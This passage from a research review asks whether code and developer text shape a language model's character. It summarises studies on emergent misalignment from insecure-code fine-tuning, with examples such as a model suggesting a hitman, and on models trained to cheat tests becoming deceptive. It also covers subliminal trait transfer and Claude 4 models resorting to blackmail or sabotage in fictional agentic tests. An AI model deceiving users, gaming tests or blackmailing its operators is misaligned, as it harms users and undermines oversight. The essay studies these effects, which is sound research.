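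Every change was from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it, so the models may simply have become more argumentative when they wrote at length. The changes could also reflect free-market libertarian views that multiple choice had hidden, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 4 of 6 economic changes for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral.

That possibility is a particular problem for research on developer text. Programmers often correct each other on forums, and a model trained on those exchanges might learn to disagree more often. Its score on the compass could then move towards libertarian even if its views on markets and the state had not changed.

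### How repeated questions help

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, developed a method for dealing with unstable answers, and the later study of training data mostly follows it. Each of the 239 policy statements has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite. The researchers combine each version with 12 sets of instructions, which differ in wording and answer order, to make 72 prompts per statement. They sample 30 answers to each prompt, or 2,160 answers per statement.

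The 2024 study used these repetitions to filter out statements on which a model failed any consistency test. The later study averaged the answers instead. If a model supports free childcare in 80% of its answers and opposes it in 20%, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on that statement. If it switches sides with every change of wording, it scores about 0, which counts as no clear view.

The reversed versions also reduce the distortion caused by a model's tendency to disagree. If each version counts equally, a model that rejects all six, four favouring a policy and two opposing it, scores (−4 + 2) / 6, or −0.33. With a single wording, it would have scored −1. The distortion should be smaller still over a whole issue, because some of the original statements favour the policy and others oppose it.

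This is much better than asking once, and it makes the models' opposition to free-market policy hard to dismiss as an accident of wording. But the models still have to choose a side, and the setting is still a bare question. Trhlik and colleagues showed that settings such as a Reddit post or a news article change models' preferences. They also studied how models trade one outcome against another, and found that broad priorities stayed similar across settings, but the exchange rate between two outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model's general opposition to free markets may therefore carry over to new settings better than its exact score does.

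### Questions close to the hacker ethic

The hacker ethic overlaps with these tests in only a few places. The compass includes the statement about questioning all authority and another that governments have curbed civil liberties too much in the name of counter-terrorism. An old-fashioned hacker would agree with both, but many people who have never written a program would too, so agreement can't distinguish the hacker ethic from ordinary social liberalism.

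Ceron and colleagues' "law and order" category includes surveillance, which hackers have traditionally opposed. In the 2024 study, the larger models' answers favored law and order, though they leaned left on most other issues. In the later study, which tested different models, most showed almost no preference. Neither result looks like a strong distrust of authority, but the category also covers policing, criminal justice and public safety. A model whose answers favored longer prison sentences and less surveillance would score near zero, so the average would not show its opposition to surveillance.

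Programmers also argue about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, it was among the most common topics in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. The topic analysis didn't record whether the documents supported or opposed it. Net neutrality is a useful issue for future tests because the hacker ethic favours equal access to the network, while free-market libertarians usually oppose the regulation that would guarantee it.

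A proper test would need more questions of this kind, and would have to allow for other reasons that an assistant might give a particular answer:

| Question | Hacker ethic | Free-market libertarian | Other influences on an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May anyone copy a paywalled research paper? | Yes | Divided, since many defend intellectual property | Copyright rules in its training |
| Should the state be able to read encrypted messages? | No | No | Most security experts also say no |
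| Should governments have to publish the software they pay for? | Yes | Divided | Its developer may sell closed software |
| May a researcher publish a security flaw that the maker has ignored? | Usually yes | Divided | Training against helping with cyberattacks |
| Should employers ignore degrees and look at people's code? | Yes | The employer should decide | A general preference for fairness |

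The question about encryption is the least useful in the table, because nearly every outlook that might shape the model's answer favours the same one. The question about paywalled papers is more informative, but the developer's own rules also influence the answer, which makes it harder to attribute to any outlook.

### Why an assistant's answers are hard to interpret

Companies train assistants to handle many of these subjects in particular ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behavior, includes a section on respecting creators' rights. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be even-handed on contested political questions. An assistant that declines to endorse copying research papers may be following rules like these, whatever its pretraining text contained.

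Safety training also makes it easy to confuse what an assistant will help with and what opinions it expresses. An assistant may refuse to write a program that breaks the digital lock on a tractor but still say, when asked about the law, that owners should have the right to repair their machines. The refusal reflects a rule about risky requests, while the answer about the law is closer to a view about ownership. A researcher who counted refusals as opposition to the hacker ethic would mostly be measuring how cautious the company that trained the assistant is.

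Rozado moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of politically aligned text. Post-training alone could therefore explain a political difference between two commercial models.

Testing base models would avoid that problem, but their answers to political tests can be too incoherent to interpret. Rozado called his base-model results inconclusive for this reason, and Pythia's invalid answers had a similar effect in Ceron and colleagues' study.

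A researcher might try to get around this by asking an assistant to play a programmer. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and repeated the compass test for each. Across personas, the smaller models covered 14% to 35% of the compass, and the largest covered up to 49%. The topic of a persona's description was associated with consistent political shifts, even though the team had added no political labels. If a programmer persona made a model more libertarian, that would show only what the model has learned about programmers' reputation.

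Looking at what coding assistants do may be more informative. An assistant asked to create a new software project often has to choose a licence. A permissive licence lets companies build closed products from the code, while a copyleft licence, the kind Stallman championed, does not. A researcher could request a thousand small projects without mentioning licences and count how often the assistant chooses each kind.

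Even this would need a comparison between models that differ only in their training text. Permissive licences are common, and the StarCoder2 team excluded copyleft code from its corpus, so a model may choose a permissive licence simply because it has seen so many. To separate habit from values, the researcher could add a detail to some requests, such as the user's worry that a large company will take the code and give nothing back. A model that had absorbed Stallman's version of the hacker ethic should then switch to copyleft more often than a model trained without developer discussion.

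## How training on code examples can change character

Code can change a model's character even when it contains no opinions. In the best-known demonstration, training on programs with hidden security flaws made models malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. This is strong evidence that models learn more than skills from code, though malice is very different from curtness or libertarian politics.

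### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They first reported the experiment in a 2025 preprint, then in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). The answers contained only code, and the requests did not mention security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it, then gives everyone with access to the computer permission to change the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

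The team then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make a quick buck. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the team discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take.

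The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and lower for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from Alibaba, showed the strongest effect. But the Qwen model's rate on the plain questions stayed below 8% in the training runs plotted in the 2026 paper.

These figures depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly more misaligned in each of two training runs. One of these was DeepSeek-V3.1.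 Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", its secure-code version wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

A narrow test can also miss a change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on insecure code, once each. The average misalignment rate was zero on the original eight questions, but discriminatory answers to other prompts increased by 18% of the maximum possible increase. An increase of that size would take a rate of 20% to about 34%.

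### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues' controls help explain what the models learned. One set of models trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure code was identical, its flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depended on the assistant's apparent intent.

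The legitimate request didn't remove the effect completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wrapped the eight questions in text about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests. GPT-4.1 models from the legitimate-purpose control then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the plain questions. GPT-4o models reached only 0.3%, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt.

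The insecure GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers significantly more often when Betley and colleagues required answers in JSON, a data format that programmers use, or as Python strings. The Python format raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure model they tested, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked the plain questions.

The researchers also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It responded to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application for it to complete. The base model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, more often than the finished assistant did in the same setting, while the one trained on secure code did not. Some answers were ambiguous, such as a line of code that would make a web page display "join my cult", which could be read as insecure code or as a misaligned answer. Still, the result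 suggests that the effect doesn't require post-training and that the model already learns to link bad code with bad character during pretraining.

### The author that an answer implies

The controls fit the persona selection model, which holds that training a language model on an answer makes it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. A programmer who adds a security hole without mentioning it is probably careless or hostile, while one who adds it because a teacher asked for an example is being helpful.

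Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an honest programmer's answers contain a flaw 10% of the time and a saboteur's 80% of the time. Each flawed answer makes the odds that the author is the saboteur 8 times higher, and five in a row make them nearly 33,000 times higher. But if the user asks for a flaw, suppose both include one 95% of the time. A flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so it is no evidence of which one wrote it.

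In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example, then removed it for testing. The resulting model still wrote insecure code but showed hardly any of the broad misalignment. They argue that the instruction makes the bad code less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

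An instruction that described code with subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code for users did not, so the content of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues used the method in a more harmless case. They trained a model on mathematics answers written in capitalised Spanish, and told it during training that it always speaks Spanish. As a result, it answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

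Inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues gave inoculated GPT-4.1 models instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" and got misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A user could easily write that instruction to try to make a model more trustworthy.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that character changed late in training, after the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task. This is a problem for the simplest version of the implied-author account, because if every flawed answer is evidence about character, the character should change early. In five of the seven training runs where character changed, stopping early prevented the change, and the models still learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues also saw misalignment appear after the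 first differences in coding, but they doubted that stopping early would be a reliable fix, because the misalignment and the coding differences kept increasing together.

The training examples don't need to be harmful. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes didn't cause misalignment. The "malicious" instruction reduced the misalignment here too, so the team suggests that the model associated even odd musical preferences with malice. The model may instead have learned a character unlike a normal assistant's, with malice as one of several consequences. This experiment is more relevant to programmers' attitudes than the insecure-code one because developer text is full of minority tastes, but nobody appears to have tested the effect of training on those tastes.

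### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the implied author inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, yielding 2.1 million features.

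They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, including insecure code and incorrect advice. They measured how much each feature's average activity increased, then tested the 1,000 features with the largest increases by steering with each one. Ten features stood out because steering towards them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

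The strongest feature was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen joking about the buildings they had shot at. In chat logs, it is active on prompts in which users ask a model to play someone without ethics. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character. In their main comparison, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

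Several of the other features are closer to irreverence. They respond to sarcastic bad advice, satire and scathing reviews. A programmer's sarcasm might activate them too, but the examples Wang and colleagues publish come mostly from journalism, fiction and role-play.

So the malicious character probably came from other text the model had already learned from, rather than from the code, and the insecure examples made that character more likely to appear. In a reinforcement-learning experiment that supports this, the team rewarded a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had no safety training for writing insecure code, and its written reasoning began to mention a "bad boy persona". A reward is a number that doesn't describe a persona, so the persona must have come from the model.

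The kind of bad code also affected which traits appeared. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice were more likely to give harmful advice. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automatic tests, the model scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive. For example, it confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have.

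If the same mechanism works for milder traits, terse code might make a model more like a terse person in general. That is only an extrapolation, because the experiments used code that suggests dishonesty or danger, and a short function with no comments is much weaker evidence of whether its author is friendly.

*Follow the Gradient* describes a competing explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who found that different misaligned models converge on a shared internal direction. They argue that behaving badly in general is an easier and more stable solution for training to find than behaving badly on only one task. On this view, the breadth of the effect depends on how the network stores behaviour as well as on what the examples imply about their author.

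### Traits that pass through a model's own code

A model can also learn a trait from text that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A "student" model trained on the remaining sequences also develops a preference for owls. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

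Blank and colleagues explain this transfer with steering vectors. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This obviously changes its answers about animals and slightly changes everything else it writes. A student that started from the same model can imitate those slight changes by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They found the same mechanism with code. They also tested other directions, including one for conciseness, and found that students always learned the direction applied to their teacher.

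A shared starting model helps a lot but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small base models through number sequences. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and measured the margin in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
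|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a small model's parameters, as pretraining does.

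Human programmers share no starting weights with a language model, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect their attitudes to pass through their code. It is more relevant to AI-written code, which now makes up a large share of new code on GitHub. A company that trains a model on code from another version of the same model could pass on a habit that no reviewer would notice. A different company's model would probably absorb much less. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the owl preference does not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

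### Ordinary code

No study covered here found a comparable effect from ordinary code. In the most direct test, reported in an appendix, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written code, including vulnerable functions from public repositories, secure functions from the same collection, and general Python and C# functions. Fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset, after excluding models that had become incoherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, even after training on the vulnerable functions.

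This fits the implied-author account, since most flaws in public repositories are honest mistakes. But the test was limited. With some settings, models became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so the models that stayed coherent may have learned little from the code. The researchers also looked for malice, not curtness or political views.

One of the incoherent models, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time. When a user asked, with some swearing, how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it recommended a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". That sounds like a joke from an internet forum, although the training data contained functions, not conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect that human-written answers disrupt the model because they differ from what it would write itself. After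 GPT-4o made small changes to the answers in four of the datasets, models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned.

The secure-code controls provide more evidence about harmless code, though their examples are also synthetic. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four recent models on Betley and colleagues' two datasets. They scored the models' answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is more aligned.

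| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code left the OpenAI models' scores unchanged or slightly higher, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models by 5 to 11 points. Costa and Vicente used different training methods for the two families, which might explain the difference. Harmless code can evidently affect general behaviour in some models, though less than insecure code does. The scores don't show whether the new answers were ruder, stranger or simply worse.

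Training on secure code also made the models' questionnaire answers less consistent. Costa and Vicente asked the models to answer as 100 different characters and repeated each question ten times. On a questionnaire about moral values, the consistency of the repeated answers fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. For GPT-4o's answers to a Big Five personality test, the respective drops were 57% and 77%. A personality score that changes after training on code may therefore have changed because the answers became less stable.

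*Objective Matters* (2026) reports a weaker effect from school mathematics, another narrow but harmless subject. Training a Llama model on it mostly produced no statistically clear change in the model's scores for "dark" personality traits such as narcissism. This result can't replace a test on code, but it suggests that harmless training data need not change character much.

In the insecure-code experiments, every example was an answer from the assistant, so any bad intent belonged to the assistant. Ordinary code in pretraining, by contrast, comes from millions of files written by different people, and nothing identifies those people with the future assistant. Much of this code also has comments or documentation that explain its purpose.

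The proportions are different too. With the invented numbers used earlier, an honest programmer would write a collection in which 10% of the answers are flawed. The saboteur becomes the better explanation only when about 42% are flawed. Wang and colleagues tested dilution by mixing secure and insecure answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, although the test detected no misaligned answers until the percentage was much higher.

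That early activity could mean that dilution hides some of the effect. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they asked for the answers as Python strings, a model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. If the small share of bad code in real repositories does affect a model's character, tests that use ordinary conversation may miss the effect.

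## What post-training keeps and what a coding context brings back

Post-training makes an assistant polite by default, but it doesn't erase the model's ability to be rude. Researchers have found an internal direction for impoliteness that forms very early in pretraining and still works in the finished assistant. There is much less evidence on whether working with code brings back a programmer's manners. In the closest experiment, long coding sessions made assistants more opinionated and wordier, but sessions on other work also changed their manner.

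### Tracing persona vectors through training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose intermediate versions are public. Impoliteness meant a rude or hostile tone, so it doesn't cover replies that are merely curt.

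To find the direction for a trait, the team had the model write two sets of texts. For evil, one prompt described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm, then posed a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The opposite prompt described a harmless Alex. They used a character because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. Another AI model scored the texts, and the team kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They then averaged the activations in one layer over each set and subtracted:

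*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

This *v* is the persona vector. To steer a model with it, the team added a scaled copy to the same layer's activations while the model was writing:

new activation = old activation + *c* × *μ* × *v* / |*v*|

Dividing *v* by its length leaves only its direction. *μ* is the average length of the activations in that layer, and *c* sets the size of the push as a fraction of *μ*. If *μ* is 50 and *c* is 0.1, the push is 5 units long. The scaling matters because activations change in size during pretraining, so a push of fixed length could be strong at one point and weak at another.

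The first working vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly the first 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil vector had close to its full effect almost as soon as the team could measure it, while the humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining. It worked better in a second model, Apertus-8B, so its weakness may be specific to OLMo.

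A steering vector can work and still have only a modest effect on what the model writes. In one comparison, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The early vectors also only partly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the overlap is real, but the directions changed a great deal during training.

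The team did not vary the training data, so the results can't show which text made the model impolite. Arguments on GitHub may have contributed, but so may novels and comments under news articles.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

Vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied them after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, probably because the example answers were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after preference training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

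The evil vector had more effect after fine-tuning than before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. But in the tests that applied the same vectors at every stage, those vectors came from the base model, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that has learned to follow instructions also responds more to steering.

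All of these results describe how far steering moves a model, not how the model behaves without it. Suppose two assistants both score 1 out of 100 for rudeness in ordinary use, and the same steering raises one to 40 and the other to 10. The second is harder to make rude, but a user who never steers either model would find them equally polite. The finding that fine-tuning "suppresses" impoliteness therefore describes how the model responds to steering. It is consistent with the idea that post-training makes assistants courteous, but it doesn't measure how courteous they are in ordinary use.

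The same push can also affect personas differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 that tracks which tasks the model prefers. They derived it from the default Assistant, but it also controlled the choices of six prompted personas. Pushing along it made an evil persona more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was. A model can therefore keep what it needs to play a character while showing little of that character by default.

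Almost any model trained on a wide range of text should have an impolite vector, so finding one in a finished assistant is no evidence that developer text made the assistant impolite.

### A nerdy habit that came from a reward

The best argument that post-training decides character is a case in which OpenAI traced a habit in its models to the source. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), the models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

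"Nerdy", a personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across responses. This argument is weak because a habit learned from nerdy people on the internet would also appear mostly when the model is prompted to act like a nerd.

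The evidence from training is much stronger. OpenAI found that, in 76.2% of datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures than for answers to the same problems that didn't. The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which may have reinforced the habit.

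OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees testing the model in Codex, the company's coding assistant, noticed that it often mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to limit this.

The goblins in Codex may have reached users through a training decision that had nothing to do with code. The model probably did learn to associate nerds with goblins from pretraining text, but the reward turned that association into a habit. Users could easily have blamed programmers, because "gremlin" is an old engineers' word for the cause of an unexplained fault and fantasy creatures fit the popular image of a programmer's hobbies.

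### When character training carries over

OpenAI's reward affected behaviour more widely than the company intended. Anthropic has often had the opposite problem, where training changed Claude's behaviour only in situations like those in the training data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. The model worked as an agent in these tests, using tools such as email, but nearly all its training in good conduct had consisted of chat. The team's explanation is that a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining when it has had little such training for the situation. It may have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI from science fiction. In one test, the misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than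 Claude.

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice on their own dilemmas, worked even better and also improved results on a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

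These experiments concern serious misconduct, so applying them to manners is an extrapolation. If a company rewards courtesy in chat but judges coding work only by whether the tests pass, the assistant's tone in a commit message might depend more on pretraining than its tone in chat does. The gap would be in training on manners during coding, since companies already train heavily on code. Claude's name had some effect in the dilemmas, so a model might also be ruder when it writes as a maintainer than when it writes as itself. Nobody appears to have tested either idea.

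Narrow training is still a problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may explain why goblin metaphors spread when good character did not. It presents a mathematical framework for which traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. Goblin metaphors would count as such a strategy because they raised the reward on many kinds of problem, while courtesy that earns a reward only in chat would not.

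### Testing the coding context

The mixture formula predicts that developers' manners should return when a prompt looks like developer text. Trhlik and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing a model's preferences across writing tasks, but they did not include coding, and they measured choices between countries and outcomes rather than tone.

Their results do suggest that a model's answers to a bare question are a poor guide to its answers in other contexts. On subjective questions about countries, all five models favoured the Global North more with the bare question than on average across contexts, and favoured the Global South more when writing a video script. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, compared with 15 for the smallest Llama model.

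Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested what a long coding session does to an assistant's manner. They copied a real Claude Code session of 1,242 turns at 12 points. In each copy, they asked the model to set the coding task aside and answer an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they gave the same model meaningless filler of the same length before the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, from 0 to 3, and the team calculated:

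drift = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

A typical model said it had no preferences after filler, but after the coding session it might choose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Of the 23 models tested, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. The drift usually appeared early and did not grow as the session went on.

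A returning programmer persona is an unlikely explanation for the drift, even though having a favourite language is typical of programmers. The drift also appeared after one session spent writing a manuscript and another spent on other documents. Unrelated sessions, and real sessions in shuffled order, had similar effects. The transcripts were full of an AI agent's messages, so a model could have been copying the agent's style instead of a human programmer's.

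Reply length also changed in the opposite direction from the stereotype of terse Stack Overflow answers. In another test, the team asked for a single command with no introduction. Several models wrote far more after the coding session than after filler, at least ten times as much in the strongest cases.

The size of the drift is also uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions in their collection, the average drift was only 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed about whether there was any drift, and when the ratings of a Claude judge and a GPT judge were averaged, the result was indistinguishable from zero. Newer models vary widely, with a drift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The experiment can't show how a model talks while coding, because none of the ratings measured politeness and the questions deliberately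 took the model away from its work.

A direct comparison of chat with coding would also have to exclude the instructions that coding products give their models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows how much these instructions vary. It describes one agent whose prompt begins with little more than "You are a helpful assistant", while recent versions of Codex have an elaborate section on personality. OpenHands is the only one of the eleven that leaves the length of replies largely to the model.

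The best evidence that a code-like prompt can bring a trait back is still the work on insecure code, where models that seemed harmless in ordinary conversation gave malicious answers when asked to write them as Python strings. But those models had acquired the trait when researchers fine-tuned them on code. It is plausible but untested that a code-like prompt would also bring back manners learned in pretraining. A simple test would give one assistant the same vague complaint in an issue tracker and on a cooking site, with no other instructions, and have readers rate how courteous its replies are.

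### Setting the persona during pretraining

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the method in Minder and colleagues' experiment with written reflections, is meant to keep the assistant's character from depending on whatever the corpus contains. The model learns the intended character from the start of pretraining, and post-training then attaches it to the assistant.

Minder and colleagues drew their text from the Dolma 3 mix. They added a reflection to every document that a classifier rated as harmful, and to a random selection of harmless documents of the same total length. Each reflection averaged 53 tokens and responded only to the part of the document before it. After pretraining, every model was trained on the same 300,000 conversations, whose answers expressed the same character.

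The team also trained a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents. Its values resembled those of the ordinary model, which was trained without the reflections, so removing bad text had less effect than adding a good character. If manners work the same way, deleting rude forum threads might change an assistant less than adding a courteous voice alongside them.

One result shows that something learned only in pretraining can appear in an assistant without steering. The reflections often cited numbered articles of the written principles. For five of these articles, the team removed every post-training example that cited them, then gave the models prompts that would normally lead to a citation. The model trained on reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles 21% as often as usual, on average, while the ordinary model never cited them.

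The values from early training were also hard to remove. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened every model's values, but the models that had seen reflections from the start kept their lead. They were no better than the others at resisting harmful requests. Compliance with one set of these requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training brought compliance back to about 2%.

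In smaller models, the wording of the reflections mattered. Third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents did little to help these models follow the principles. This is a reason to doubt that an assistant simply takes on the character of all the text it is trained on.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that starting from the first token may not be essential. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents and stories after ordinary pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models trained on documents about their intended principles. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections did not change their models' priorities, but they used small models and short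 reflections instead of full documents, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The method has not been tested on tone. Minder and colleagues measured values mostly by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to fixed answers, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They also state that only web text needs reflections and that code does not, but none of their experiments compared the two. A rude comment in a source file would probably not count as harmful, so even in their data it would have had only about a 6% chance of receiving a reflection.
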